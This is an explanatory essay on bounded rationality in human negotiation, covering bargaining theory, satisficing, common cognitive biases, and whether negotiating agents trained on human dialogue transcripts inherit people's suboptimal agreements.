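# Bounded Rationality in Human Negotiation and Its Effect on Agents Trained on Human Dialogues

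## What a good negotiation outcome is, and what bounded rationality means

In a negotiation, two or more parties whose interests partly conflict look for an agreement that each prefers to no agreement. Haggling over a used car, bargaining over wages and drafting a treaty are all examples. Economists have mostly asked what the parties would agree on if they reasoned perfectly, while psychologists have asked what people actually do. Much of the difference between the two answers comes from bounded rationality, which means making decisions with limited information, computation and time. These limits lead people to settle for an outcome that is good enough instead of the best one.

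That distance now matters in practice because engineers train software agents to negotiate, and one obvious way to train them is on transcripts of people bargaining. If those people bargained badly, the agents may learn to do the same. Whether they do depends first on what "badly" means, which is less obvious than it seems.

### What a deal is worth

Suppose someone selling a bicycle has a standing offer of $60 from a dealer, and a private buyer could get an equivalent bicycle elsewhere for $100. Each party's reservation value is the worst deal it should accept, given what it would get without an agreement. Here it is $60 for the seller and $100 for the buyer. The prices in between form the zone of possible agreement, the range of deals that both parties prefer to no agreement. The surplus, which is the total gain from a deal, is $40. At a price of $90, the seller gets $30 of the surplus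 and the buyer gets $10.

Bergemann, Ghili and colleagues (2026), in *Training Language Models for Bilateral Trade with Private Information*, write the same thing in symbols. If the seller's reservation price is *s* and the buyer's is *b*, the zone is the interval from *s* to *b* and the surplus is *b − s*. If *b* is lower than *s*, no price suits both and the right outcome is no deal. Closing a deal is therefore not a success in itself, and a negotiator who always closes one will sometimes end up worse off than with no deal.

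When the parties negotiate only the price of one object, the surplus is $40 at any price in the zone, and they can only divide it. When they negotiate over several things, the size of the surplus also depends on the deal. For example, two parties, A and B, must divide two books, one hat and three balls. A values each book at 1 point, the hat at 2 and each ball at 2, while B values them at 3, 1 and 1. The whole pool is worth 10 points to each party, and both get nothing if they fail to agree, so each has a reservation value of zero. Neither can see the other's values. In *Deal or No Deal?*, Lewis, Yarats and colleagues (2017) gave people recruited online a task of this form.

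There are 24 ways to hand out the six items. An obvious one is a near-even split in which A takes one book, the hat and one ball, and B takes the other book and two balls. Each gets 5 points, so the split looks fair, and both may be content with it. But both do better if B takes both books and A takes everything else, which gives A 8 points and B 6. They can get there from the near-even split with a single swap. A gives B its book, so A loses 1 point and B gains 3, and B gives A two balls, so B loses 2 points and A gains 4. This is logrolling, trading concessions across issues so that each party gets what it values more.

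A deal is Pareto-optimal if no other deal would improve it for one party without making the other worse off. The near-even split fails that test and the 8–6 deal passes it, but so do a good many others:

| What B receives (A takes the rest) | Points to A | Points to B | Sum | Product | Pareto-optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| One book, two balls | 5 | 5 | 10 | 25 | No |
| One book | 9 | 3 | 12 | 27 | Yes |
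| Both books | 8 | 6 | 14 | 48 | Yes |
| Both books, one ball | 6 | 7 | 13 | 42 | Yes |
| Both books, two balls | 4 | 8 | 12 | 32 | Yes |

Ten of the 24 divisions are Pareto-optimal, including the one in which A takes the entire pool. The criterion rules out waste but doesn't measure how the pool is shared, so a party that gave everything away could still score perfectly on it.

This is the basis for the usual distinction between creating value and dividing it. Moving from 5–5 to 8–6 creates value. Moving from 8–6 to 6–7 only shifts value towards B, and it lowers the total because A gives up 2 points for B to gain 1. The two activities also interfere with each other. To find the swap, A has to reveal that it values balls more than books, and B may use that knowledge to demand more in exchange for the balls.

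### Three standards of "optimal"

When many deals are Pareto-optimal, the literature contains at least three answers to which one a perfect negotiator should reach, and these answers rest on quite different assumptions.

Nash (1950), in *The Bargaining Problem*, asked what two ideal bargainers could reasonably expect. He assumed that both are highly rational, that they have equal bargaining skill and that each has full knowledge of the other's tastes. He then laid down conditions that any sensible answer should meet. The parties should not settle on a deal when another would give both of them more. If the situation looks the same from either side, they should gain equally. And if they would choose a certain deal from a large set of possibilities, they should still choose it when some of the others drop out. Nash also took it that each party's scale of satisfaction has no natural unit, so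 that doubling all of A's numbers should change nothing. Only one rule meets all these conditions: choose the deal that maximises

(*u*A − *d*A) × (*u*B − *d*B)

where *u* is what a party gets from the deal and *d* what it gets without one. In the books, hats and balls example both *d*'s are zero, so the formula is simply A's points times B's. The near-even split scores 25 and the 8–6 deal 48, the highest of all 24 divisions. It remains the highest if the parties may also settle items by lottery, which Nash allowed.

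The Nash solution does not always split the gains equally. In Nash's example, Bill and Jack barter goods without money, and by the values Nash assigned to the goods, Bill gains 12 and Jack gains 5. When the parties can pay each other in money that both value equally, the solution gives each the same profit.

Nash left out the haggling. Rubinstein (1982), in *Perfect Equilibrium in a Bargaining Model*, put it back in. Two players take turns proposing how to divide a pie, and the other accepts or refuses and makes the next proposal. Delay is costly: each round of waiting multiplies the worth of the pie by *d*1 for player 1 and by *d*2 for player 2, both numbers between 0 and 1. When player 1 proposes, it is enough to offer player 2 what player 2 could get by refusing and proposing a round later, discounted for the wait. Player 2 reasons likewise. If *x* is player 1's share when player 1 proposes,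 and *y* is player 2's share when player 2 proposes, then

1 − *x* = *d*2·*y* and 1 − *y* = *d*1·*x*, so that *x* = (1 − *d*2) / (1 − *d*1·*d*2).

Rubinstein proved that this is the only division possible when both players make only threats they would carry out. A player's share increases with their patience. If both discount at 0.9, the player who opens gets about 53% of the pie. If player 2 is less patient and discounts at 0.8, the opener gets about 71%. The division is also rather sensitive to how delay hurts the players. If each player loses a fixed sum per round instead of a fraction, and the opener loses less than the other player, the opener gets everything.

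Binmore, Rubinstein and Wolinsky (1986) showed in *The Nash Bargaining Solution in Economic Modelling* that the outcome of alternating offers approaches the Nash solution as the pressure to settle quickly becomes negligible. In the example of the books, hats and balls, with lotteries allowed and a discount factor of 0.9 for both parties, A gets about 8.1 and B 5.7 if A opens, and about 7.3 and 6.4 if B does. As the discount factor rises towards 1, both pairs of payoffs approach the Nash solution of 8 and 6.

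Both results describe negotiations between perfect reasoners. A negotiator who faces an actual person may want a third standard, the best reply to that particular partner. This standard doesn't assume that the partner is rational, but the negotiator has to know, or guess well, what the partner will do. Suppose B is tired and will accept anything worth at least 3 points. A's best reply is to offer one book and keep 9 points. If B is instead stubborn and refuses anything below 7, A's best reply is to offer both books and a ball and keep 6. A negotiator who insisted on the Nash solution would get one point less than the best reply earns with the tired partner, and nothing with the stubborn one.

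This third standard matters for software that deals with the public. Rosenfeld and Kraus argue in *Modeling Agents Based on Aspiration Adaptation Theory* that such agents should be based on a model of how people actually decide, because people often do not act as expected-utility theory and game theory prescribe. So the same agent can be optimal by one standard and mediocre by another, and a claim that it bargains "suboptimally" means little unless we know which standard is being used.

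### Why a missed deal need not be a mistake

Negotiators can fail to make a beneficial trade without making an error, as Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983) showed in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*. They considered one seller, one buyer and one object. Each party knows what the object is worth to itself but has only a probability distribution for its worth to the other. The two ranges of possible values overlap, so trade may or may not be worthwhile. Either party can walk away, and no outsider subsidises the deal. Under these conditions, no bargaining rules can lead self-interested parties to trade in exactly the cases where the buyer values the object more than the seller does.

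The reason is that both sides can gain by misrepresenting their values. A seller who asks for slightly more than the object is worth to him earns more on most sales and loses only those on which he would have earned little. The buyer gains in the same way by bidding low. When the buyer values the object only slightly more than the seller does, the two exaggerations push the asking price above the bid, and no sale takes place.

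Myerson and Satterthwaite calculated how much of the possible gain from trade is lost when each party's value is equally likely to be any amount between $0 and $100. Under the rules that yield the largest expected gains, a sale happens only if the buyer values the object at least $25 more than the seller does. A simple game achieves this result: both parties write down a price at the same time, and if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the midpoint. Chatterjee and Samuelson had shown that in equilibrium the seller asks for two thirds of his value plus $25, while the buyer bids two thirds of hers plus $8.33. If the seller values the object at $50 and the buyer values it at $70, he asks for $58.33, she bids $55, and they lose a possible gain of $20. Neither has made a mistake, because each price is the best response to how the other side sets prices. Over all possible pairs of values, these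 rules lose about 44% of the worthwhile trades but only about 16% of the possible gains, because the trades that fail are those with the smallest gains.

The theorem applies only when the gains from trade are uncertain and the parties' values can fall anywhere in their ranges. Figueroa (2026) includes the first condition when restating the theorem in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi‐Asset Bilateral Trading*. Myerson and Satterthwaite show why the second matters with a counterexample in which the seller's value is either 1 or 4 and the buyer's is either 0 or 3, and the rule "sell at 2 if both are willing" works perfectly. *Efficient Bilateral Trade* (2015) relaxes another assumption, that money simply adds to or subtracts from a party's satisfaction, and finds that efficient trade is then often possible.

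The theorem also does not carry over directly to the negotiation over books, hats and balls, where no money changes hands and nearly every division leaves both parties better off than no agreement. Failing to agree is therefore harder to excuse there than in a negotiation over a price. But sensible people may still miss the 8–6 deal because they don't know each other's values. To show that negotiators made a mistake, one has to show that they could have reached a better deal with what they knew or could have found out by asking, not just that an observer who knows both sets of values can see one.

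### Satisficing

Private information limits even perfect reasoners. Herbert Simon's 1955 paper *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* examines the limits of the reasoner. The "economic man" of standard theory can assign a definite value to every possible outcome, rank all outcomes consistently, and predict the result of each course of action, or at least the probability of each possible result. Simon saw no evidence that people perform these computations in any complex situation. He proposed replacing economic man with a decision-maker who has limited knowledge and ability and simplifies the problem until it is manageable.

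The central simplification is to sort outcomes into satisfactory and unsatisfactory ones, with the aspiration level as the boundary. Simon's example is a homeowner who regards $15,000 as an acceptable price. Offers come in one after another, and the owner takes the first that reaches that price, without asking whether a better one might follow. The aspiration level rises when satisfactory options are easy to find and falls when they are hard to find. Simon later coined the word "satisfice" for this behaviour. The phrase "bounded rationality" also came later, in a 1957 book, as Competition Policy International noted when reprinting the article. Brown (2004), in *Consideration of the origin of Herbert Simon's theory of "satisficing" (1933‐1947)*, traces the idea itself back to Simon's *Administrative Behavior* of 1947.

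Looking for a good enough option can save a lot of effort. Simon estimated that in the middle of a chess game, there are about 10²⁴ legal ways to play the next sixteen moves, eight by each player. By looking for a clearly good move instead of the best one, he could cut the sequences worth examining to fewer than 100.

Simon answered the objection that satisficing is only optimising with the cost of search included, so that the homeowner stops because looking further is not worth the trouble. In an appendix, he worked out that an ideal seller would refuse any offer below the price he can expect to get by waiting and choosing well from then on. To compute that price, the seller needs virtually complete information about the probability of every future offer. Real sellers do not have it, and they generally do not know what further search will cost them or bring them. They start high, watch what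 comes in and adjust. Whether this is irrational seems to depend partly on how the word is defined. It is a sensible procedure for someone who lacks the information, but it will often end in a worse price than someone with the information would get.

A person's reservation value depends on what happens without a deal, while their aspiration level is what they have come to regard as satisfactory. The two can be far apart. In the books, hats and balls example, A's reservation value is 0, but if A hopes for half the pool's value, its aspiration level is 5. The near-even split meets that level, and if B hopes for the same, both stop there. They don't find a better split mainly because they lack information about each other and, once satisfied, have no reason to look for it. Computation is hardly an obstacle, since anyone with both sets of values could check all 24 divisions in a few minutes.

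### Several goals, one at a time

Unlike Simon's homeowner, who cares about one number, most negotiators care about several things that they cannot easily weigh against one another. The economist Reinhard Selten developed aspiration adaptation theory for decisions of this kind, beginning the work with Heinz Sauermann in the early 1960s. As Selten (2011) describes it in *Reaching Good Decisions without Utility and Probability Judgements*, the decision-maker has several goals, an aspiration level for each and an order of urgency among them, but no formula that combines them into a single score. If her current aspirations are feasible, she tries to raise the most urgent one by a step, and if she cannot, she tries the next most urgent. When she can raise none of them, she stops and acts. If her initial aspirations are not feasible, she lowers one of them step by step until they are.

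A job candidate might care about salary first and days of remote work second. She starts from $60,000 and one remote day. The employer agrees to $65,000 but refuses $70,000, so she turns to remote days, gets a second one, fails to get a third, and signs. The employer might also have agreed to $60,000 with four remote days, and she might have preferred that. She never finds out, because she never asks herself how much salary a remote day is worth. Selten states that someone with a single measure of satisfaction would compare the stopping point with other efficient combinations, but that nobody in the theory does this. This is a serious omission for negotiation, because logrolling consists of such comparisons.

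The evidence for the theory is fairly good, though much of it comes from people deciding alone. Selten and colleagues had participants run a simulated monopoly for fifty periods and, in a separate experiment, a financial institution exposed to rare crises. Participants pursued more than one goal in 92% of periods in the monopoly experiment and 91% in the financial one. They mostly adjusted one aspiration at a time, as the theory predicts. The best participant in the monopoly experiment still earned over 94% of the profit that exact optimisation with full knowledge could have produced. In both experiments, however, the computer told participants truthfully what was feasible, which opponents in a negotiation do not do.

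Rosenfeld and Kraus studied over 100 negotiation sessions between people on five or six issues. They also studied nearly 70 people's descriptions of how they would solve simpler optimisation problems, and programs that nearly 100 others wrote to solve them. The overwhelming majority used key elements of the theory, even where they could have computed an optimal solution. For the negotiations, the researchers had to infer strategy from logs, which record what people did but not why. *Refining Raiffa* (2019) applies the same theory to haggling over a price, treating each concession as a step down in the negotiator's aspirations. It proposes a range of fair prices that treats the two sides' aspirations equitably, instead of the single fair price that the negotiation scholar Howard Raiffa had suggested.

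### Two ways to train an agent, and the inheritance argument

A developer can train software to negotiate in two main ways. One is imitation learning, which trains a model to predict what the people in the data did next. Here the data are human-human dialogues, which are transcripts of people negotiating with each other, and training adjusts the model to make the words they wrote more probable. The training objective does not include the value of the resulting deal.

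Reinforcement learning trains a model by trial and error to raise a score, here usually the value of its deals. The model negotiates many times, typically against a simulated partner (a second model that plays the other side), and training makes the choices that led to high scores more frequent. This pushes the model towards a best reply to that particular partner, which may not resemble the people the agent will eventually meet. Developers often use imitation first and reinforcement learning afterwards, as both Lewis and colleagues and Bergemann and colleagues did.

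Lewis and colleagues found that their purely imitative models wrote fluent messages but were "overly willing to compromise". A natural explanation is that the models had picked up the habit from the people they copied. It is an instance of a more general inheritance argument, which runs as follows:

1. People who negotiate are boundedly rational, and for that reason their agreements often fall short of deals they could have reached.
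2. Human-human dialogue data record the behaviour that produces these shortfalls, along with everything else the negotiators did.
3. Imitation learning leads a model to reproduce the behaviour in its data, whether or not that behaviour led to a good deal.
4. Nothing else in the making of the agent, such as the selection of the data, later training or planning during the negotiation, removes the shortfalls.

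An agent trained to imitate dialogues between people will reach agreements that fall short in the same ways theirs do.

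## How limited attention and foresight shape agreements

The inheritance argument starts from the claim that people miss deals they could have reached because their attention, knowledge and foresight are limited. Psychologists and economists have traced these failures to specific habits of thought. Some make negotiators overlook joint gains, some move the price towards one party, and self-serving judgement can prevent a deal altogether. The difference matters for an agent that learns from people, because a lopsided price only shifts value from one side to the other, whereas a missed swap or a failed settlement leaves both worse off.

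### Missed joint gains

Fixed-pie perception is the mistaken belief that whatever one party gains, the other must lose. It can lead two reasonable people to the near-even split of two books, one hat and three balls. A book is worth 1 point to A and 3 to B, and each other item is worth 2 to A and 1 to B. If A believes that their interests are directly opposed, A will assume that B values each item as A does. A then calculates that giving B one book and two balls leaves both with 5 points. B makes the same mistake, assuming that A values each item as B does, and also counts 5 points each.

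Suppose A considers trading its book for B's two balls, the swap that leads to the 8–6 deal. A believes the swap would leave B with only 2 points and expects B to refuse. B believes it would give B 6 points and A 4, and expects A to refuse, so neither proposes the swap even though both want it. Someone with a fixed-pie belief thinks all 24 divisions add up to 10 points and are Pareto-optimal, so they see no reason to search for a deal that is better for both sides.

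*Social perception in negotiation* (Thompson and Hastie, 1990) reports two studies of how accurately negotiators judge each other's interests. Most participants arrived expecting the other party's interests to be completely opposed to their own. Those who learned otherwise mostly did so within the first few minutes, and negotiators who learned early earned more than those who learned late. Some of that difference may reflect general skill, since quick learners are probably better negotiators in other ways. In *Judgment tasks and biases* (1990), Thompson and Hastie argue that a novice's false beliefs need not do lasting harm if the novice discovers the mistake early.

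People can also fail to notice that they want the same thing. A company may want to train its staff so it can move them between jobs, and the staff may want the training for their own security, yet each side assumes the other will resist. In *The Mythical Fixed Pie*, Bazerman (2003) describes a simulation by Leigh Thompson with eight issues, including two on which both parties had exactly the same preference. 39% of pairs failed to agree on the outcome they both preferred on at least one of those two issues. Even when pairs did agree on it, the negotiators often thought they had beaten the other side. Thompson and Hastie found this error to be unrelated to fixed-pie perception, so correcting one may not correct the other.

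Negotiators' failure to use shared interests has replicated well. *Lose-lose agreements in interdependent decision making* (Thompson and Hrebec, 1996) reviewed 32 experiments and found lose-lose agreements to be pervasive. It also reports that people sometimes accept an outcome that is worse for both sides even when they realise that their interests coincide, so mistaken beliefs cannot be the whole explanation.

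How people organise the talks is part of the problem. In *Negotiation in small groups*, Mannix, Thompson and Bazerman (1989) had groups of three negotiate over three issues with five options each. Groups that took the issues one after another were less likely to reach mutually beneficial agreements than groups that discussed packages, and groups that also decided by majority vote did worst. Once negotiators have closed an issue, they can no longer offer a concession on it in exchange for something else. The job candidate who pushes for salary first and remote days second, as Selten's theory describes, loses the same chance to trade one for the other.

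When the rules allow packages, people can bargain considerably better than the literature on bias might suggest. In *Beyond Dividing the Pie*, Khanna, Bochet and Siegenthaler (2022) found that laboratory bargainers could often trade the efficient set of issues without knowing what each issue was worth to the other side, but only if they could bundle issues. Information mattered less. In the 2021 version of the paper, by Bochet, Khanna and Siegenthaler, telling bargainers more about each other's values and costs did not raise efficiency overall. It helped when the surplus was small, but when the surplus was large, better-informed bargainers took more risks and their ideas of a fair division clashed.

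Fixed-pie thinking is sometimes reasonable. Students of ecological rationality, among them the psychologist Gerd Gigerenzer, judge a rule of thumb by how well it fits the environment in which people use it. In resource-rational analysis, which Falk Lieder and Thomas Griffiths have developed, the test is whether a better answer would have been worth the extra thought. By either test, assuming a fixed pie makes sense when price is the only issue, as when haggling over jewellery in a bazaar. Keeping quiet about one's priorities also protects against exploitation. But this defence is fairly weak when there are several issues, because the assumption is then easy to check. Thompson and Hastie's participants did most of their learning in minutes, and a negotiator could discover the swap of a book for two balls from one honest answer to "which items matter most to you?"

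A negotiator who would rather not answer that question can still find the swap in other ways. Bazerman recommends making several different offers at once that are all equally good for oneself. A could offer B a choice of both books, the hat alone or one ball alone, since A keeps 8 points in each case. The books are worth 6 points to B and the other two offers 1 point each, so B would choose the books and A would learn where their values differ. Bazerman also passes on Howard Raiffa's suggestion that parties who have already signed ask a third party to look for a deal that is better for both. Either side can veto the new deal and keep the original agreement.

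### Suspicion of the other side's proposals

Negotiators can also dismiss a good deal because of reactive devaluation, the tendency to think less of a proposal or concession after learning that it comes from the other side. Lee Ross and Constance Stillinger demonstrated this during the Cold War with an arms reduction proposal. As Bazerman reports, they told one group of people, correctly, that the proposal came from the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev, and led another group to believe that it came from President Reagan.

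| Whom the proposal favours | Told it was Gorbachev's | Told it was Reagan's |
|---|---|---|
| The Soviet Union | 56% | 27% |
| Both sides equally | 28% | 45% |
| The United States | 16% | 27% |

Maoz, Ward and colleagues (2002) found that Israeli Jews rated the same Israeli peace plan lower if they believed it was Palestinian.

Some suspicion is justified, because a proposal gives information about the person who makes it. Soviet leaders presumably did not propose treaties that they expected to harm the Soviet Union, so someone who cannot judge a treaty's details can reasonably treat its source as a clue. Bazerman quotes the congressman Floyd Spence, who went further. Spence reasoned that the Russians would accept only a treaty in their own interest, and that such a treaty could not be in America's. His conclusion is mistaken because it assumes that whatever benefits one side must harm the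 other.

According to *Egocentric interpretations of fairness* (Thompson and Loewenstein, 1992), talks fail if negotiators make no concessions, but the other side discounts any concession they do make. There is probably more room for this discounting when the terms are hard to value. Someone dividing books, hats and balls knows exactly how many points an offer is worth, whoever proposes it. Disputes over treaties, apologies or working conditions have no such point values. Professional experience may not help much, since it also teaches negotiators to ask why the other side is being generous.

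### First offers

Anchoring is the tendency of later judgements and the final price to shift toward the first number offered. The buyer and seller of the bicycle may well settle on a higher price if the seller opens at $95 than if the buyer opens at $65, even though the bicycle and their alternatives are the same. Anchoring only changes how they divide the surplus, unless an extreme opening drives the other party away.

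A buyer should give some weight to an opening price, since a high one may mean that the seller has other offers. Psychologists isolate the irrational part of this influence by using numbers that carry no information. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman had people watch a wheel of fortune, secretly rigged to stop at 10 or 65, and then estimate what percentage of United Nations members were African countries. The average guess was 25% after a 10 and 45% after a 65.

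Bergemann and colleagues cite negotiation experiments by Galinsky and Mussweiler (2001), in which first offers predicted final prices. Whoever made the first offer, buyer or seller, got the better deal. This advantage disappeared when the recipient focused on the opener's alternatives, the opener's reservation value or the recipient's own target price. All three direct attention to reasons why the first offer might be wrong. Research outside negotiation has likewise found that considering the opposite of one's first judgement is the most reliable remedy for anchoring. Warnings are much less effective. In one experiment, people saw an anchor before estimating the number of physicians in a telephone directory, and it influenced their answers even when the experimenters had told them about the effect and asked them to correct for it.

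Lieder, Griffiths and colleagues argue that anchoring can result from making good use of limited thinking time. Suppose the buyer starts from the seller's $95 but would value the bicycle at $75 after careful thought, and each minute of thought removes half of the remaining error. After two minutes she has reached $80, and a third minute would bring her only $2.50 closer. If a minute of her time is worth more than that, she should stop, and her estimate will still be biased towards the seller's price. This explains why anchors persist, but it also implies that people should adjust further when accuracy is rewarded. The evidence is mixed. Rewards seem to help when people have produced the starting number themselves, but much less when someone else has supplied it, as an opponent does.

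Experimenters have reproduced anchoring with many kinds of estimate, though a few who chose the anchor by an obviously random method, such as rolling a die, found no effect. Perhaps people are influenced mainly by numbers they take as hints. Bergemann and colleagues cite an analysis by Backus and colleagues (2020) of over 25 million eBay negotiations, in which experienced players captured more of the surplus and patient buyers paid less. Experienced players may have done better because they set better anchors, or because less successful users stopped haggling, so the result doesn't show that experience helps people resist anchors.

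### Gains, losses and the reference point

An $80 offer for the bicycle is a gain of $20 if the seller compares it with the dealer's $60, but a loss of $15 if she compares it with her asking price of $95. Kahneman and Tversky found that people tend to prefer a sure thing when choosing between gains and to gamble when choosing between losses. Accepting the offer is the sure thing and holding out is the gamble, so a seller who measures from her asking price can be expected to concede less. This may get her a better price, but it also makes it more likely that the talks will fail.

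Neale and Bazerman (1985) tested the effect of framing in simulated labour negotiations by describing the same possible settlements as either gains or losses. Negotiators who saw them described as gains conceded more and did better overall. Experience doesn't seem to remove the effect, since Neale and Northcraft (1986) found that framing also influenced professional negotiators.

Later experiments on cooperation gave inconsistent results, possibly because the effect of a loss frame depends on the goals people already have. In simple two-person dilemmas, cooperative people cooperated more when the stakes were described as losses, while self-interested people pursued their own benefit harder. People who aimed to beat the other player behaved much the same whether the stakes were described as gains or losses. If this holds for negotiation, predicting how framing will affect a deal requires knowing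 what each party wants.

### Why talks fail when a deal is available

Settling most lawsuits creates a surplus, because a trial costs both sides money. Some still go to trial, partly because each side sincerely overrates its own case. Linda Babcock, George Loewenstein and their colleagues studied this using a real Texas lawsuit over a collision between a car and a motorcycle. *Bargaining, Perception, Advocacy and Bias* (Autor, 2006) describes the procedure. The plaintiff demands $100,000. Two participants, one for each side, read the same 27 pages of testimony and know that they have the same material. They then have 30 minutes to settle, making simultaneous sealed bids every five minutes. Each pays $5,000 in legal fees whenever the bids fail to overlap, up to $25,000. If they never settle, a real judge's award of $30,560 applies, an amount they do not know while bargaining.

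Before bargaining, each participant privately guessed the judge's award, with a bonus for accuracy, and named a fair settlement. In the first of these experiments, which Loewenstein and colleagues published in 1993, plaintiffs' guesses were on average $14,527 higher than defendants', and the settlements they considered fair were on average $17,709 higher.

A gap this large might have been a result of the participants' stubbornness rather than its cause. Babcock and colleagues tested this in 1995 by varying when participants learned which side they were on. Of the pairs who knew their roles before reading the testimony, 72% settled, compared with 94% of those who learned their roles afterwards. Both groups had the same facts and incentives, so the difference must come from reading the facts as a partisan.

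Optimism about the award cannot by itself explain why a typical pair failed to settle, because the two sides' predictions still left prices that suited both. A plaintiff who expects an award of *P* and fees of $25,000 should accept anything above *P* − $25,000, and a defendant who expects an award of *D* and the same fees should pay anything up to *D* + $25,000. Before the first bid, the zone of possible agreement is therefore $50,000 − (*P* − *D*) wide. In Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff's *Creating Convergence* (1997), which used the same case, the pairs who failed to settle had predictions $41,800 apart on average, which leaves a zone of about $8,000, though some pairs will have been further apart. Disagreement about what was fair may also have prevented settlements, since in the 1993 data it predicted failure slightly better than disagreement about what the judge would award. Thompson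 and Loewenstein similarly found that strikes in their simulated labour dispute lasted longer the more the two sides' views of fairness differed.

Similar disagreements arise outside the laboratory. *Explaining Bargaining Impasse* (Babcock and Loewenstein, 1997) reviews a field study of teachers' unions and school boards in Pennsylvania, in which the two sides disagreed about which other districts were comparable. As Autor points out, the study was a survey, not an experiment, and negotiators may name convenient comparisons for tactical reasons.

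More information does not necessarily bring the parties together. It did help in an experiment by Stanley and Coursey (1990), where the colour of a chip drawn from an urn decided the "trial" and people settled more often when they could examine more chips beforehand. But a sample of chips leaves little room for interpretation. Each side can find support for its case in twenty-seven pages of testimony, and a longer file would give it more to select from.

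Awareness of the bias does not seem to help either. Babcock and colleagues found that people who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but thought themselves immune. Having participants write down the weaknesses of their own case did help. Nine of the 26 pairs who bargained without this exercise failed to settle, compared with one of the 23 pairs who did it. The average gap between the two predictions fell from $21,783 to $4,676, and a pair's combined legal fees fell by about half. The groups were small, and the students may have guessed what the experimenters hoped to see. Still, such a large effect from a few minutes' writing counts against defending the bias as a way to save mental effort. There is also no obvious reason why saving effort should push plaintiffs and defendants in opposite directions.

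The bias has replicated, but its effect on settlement looks less certain. Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment on computers. Participants who knew their role in advance again settled less often, and self-serving weighting of the legal arguments accounted for the reduction. But the effect was much smaller than in 1995, and their Bayesian analysis, which weighs how well rival hypotheses predict the data, favoured the hypothesis of no effect. They still count the replication as a success. A more cautious reading is that partisanship reliably distorts judgement, but nobody yet knows how many deals it prevents.

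Role-induced bias sets in quickly. Spamann (2020), in *Lawyers' Role-Induced Bias Arises Fast and Persists Despite Intervention*, used a classroom exercise in which 391 law students argued an insider-trading case before a mock Supreme Court. After at most 40 minutes with the case in most of the classes, over half of the students who had argued for the government predicted that it would win, compared with under a fifth of those who had argued against it. Students given their roles five days earlier were, if anything, less biased. Reminding students to answer as neutral observers made no detectable difference.

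Experienced lawyers may do somewhat better than their clients. Experiments in *Psychology, Economics, and Settlement* (Korobkin and Guthrie, 1997) suggest that lawyers judge settlement offers more in line with rational-choice theory than other people do. However, Kiser, Asher and McShane examined 2,054 California cases that went to trial or arbitration after settlement talks failed. According to *More Than a Feelin'*, an article on settlement decisions, 61% of the plaintiffs who rejected an offer were awarded less than they had been offered. Plaintiffs erred more often than defendants, though defendants' errors cost more on average. These figures exclude cases that settled, so they don't measure how often lawyers misjudge disputes in general. A plaintiff may also have good reason to refuse an offer for a small chance of a very large award.

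Negotiators also make the opposite error, accepting a deal when they would do better to walk away. *The agreement bias in negotiation* (Cohen, Leonardelli and Thompson, 2010) studied negotiations in which no price suited both sides, and found that adding one teammate made people better at walking away. The teammate helped most in the role with the most information to process, which suggests that overload is part of the cause. Solo negotiators also came across as more agreeable than teams, and negotiators who behaved more agreeably were more likely to reach an agreement, so some people may sign because they want the other side to like them.

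### Looking only one step ahead

Rubinstein's perfect bargainers work out what to offer now from what would happen later. In a negotiation with a known last round, this means reasoning from that round back to the first, which is called backward induction. *Detecting Failures of Backward Induction* (Johnson, Camerer and colleagues, 2002) tested whether people think this way. Two players had three rounds to divide a sum that began at $5.00 and halved after each refusal. Player 1 made the first and third offers, and player 2 made the second. If player 2 refused the third offer, both got nothing.

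In the last round only $1.25 is left, and player 2 has nothing to gain by refusing, so player 1 can keep practically all of it. In the second round, player 2 must therefore offer player 1 $1.25 of the $2.50 and keeps the other $1.25. Knowing this, player 1 can open by offering player 2 $1.25 and keep $3.75. Autor's general formula for three rounds gives the same answer. The opener's share is 1 − *d* + *d*², where *d* is the fraction of the pie that survives each delay, so when *d* is one half, the opener gets three quarters.

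The average opening offer was $2.11, far closer to an equal split of $2.50 than to $1.25. Players might have worked out the $1.25 answer and then offered more, out of fairness or for fear that player 2 would reject a low offer. To check, the researchers used a computer display that recorded which amounts each player looked at and for how long. Someone reasoning backwards has to study the amounts in the later rounds before making a first offer. Unless the researchers had taught them this method, players did not look at the amounts in the order or for the length of time it requires. An earlier study, *Cognition and framing in sequential bargaining for gains and losses*, had introduced the recording of what bargainers look at as a way to study how they think.

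Some participants also bargained with "robots", computer players that they knew to follow the perfect strategy, so they had no reason to be fair or to fear giving offence. In the working paper that Johnson, Camerer and colleagues (1998) circulated under the same title, ordinary offers to people averaged $2.11, which was 86 cents above the theoretical $1.25. Offers to robots averaged $1.84, only 27 cents less, and fell to $1.22 after participants were taught backward induction. The researchers concluded that most of the departure from theory came from limited computation and some from fairness. The teaching may also have hinted at what the researchers wanted, but the record of what players looked at supports the same conclusion and does not depend on the teaching.

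With training, people learned the method quickly, but it was less useful against untrained opponents. When trained participants bargained with untrained ones, offers ended up halfway between $1.25 and $2.11. An untrained partner may refuse the perfect offer, so a more generous one can be the best choice. It would therefore be wrong to count the whole distance from $1.25 as error.

High stakes do not make people look much further ahead. Klein Teeselink, van Dolder and colleagues (2022), in *High-Stakes Failures of Backward Induction*, analysed more than 40 years of the American game show *The Price Is Right*. In one of its games, three contestants take turns spinning a numbered wheel once or twice, and the highest total that does not exceed a dollar wins. The first contestant should allow for both of the others when deciding whether to spin again, but many seem to have considered only the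 next one. Choices improved over the decades, which suggests that contestants learned from earlier broadcasts.

Such a short horizon can be a good use of effort in ordinary negotiations, which seldom have a known last round or a known loss from each delay. Backward induction requires this information, so a negotiator without it who considers only the other side's likely reply is not neglecting a calculation they could have made. The laboratory game supplies the information, so it probably overstates how much short foresight hurts negotiators elsewhere.

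### Traces in a transcript

A transcript contains what negotiators wrote and perhaps what they agreed, but seldom what they believed. Thompson and Hastie analysed what participants said while thinking aloud, and found six differences between biased and accurate negotiators after five minutes of interaction. Ordinary transcripts lack this commentary. The likely clues in them are often omissions, and most clues also have innocent explanations. For example, a party who never asks about priorities may believe in a fixed pie, or may just be in a hurry.

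| Mechanism | Effect on the outcome | Visible trace in a transcript |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed-pie perception | Parties miss swaps that would help both | Nobody asks about priorities; offers split each kind of item evenly |
| Failure to notice shared interests | Both get less than they wanted on the same issue | A party "concedes" a point that the other never contested |
| Taking issues one at a time | Parties lose the chance to trade across issues | They close each issue before opening the next; no package offers |
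| Reactive devaluation | A party refuses or discounts good terms | Enthusiasm for an idea fades once the other side offers it |
| Anchoring | The price moves towards the first offer | Counter-offers and the final price stay near the opening number |
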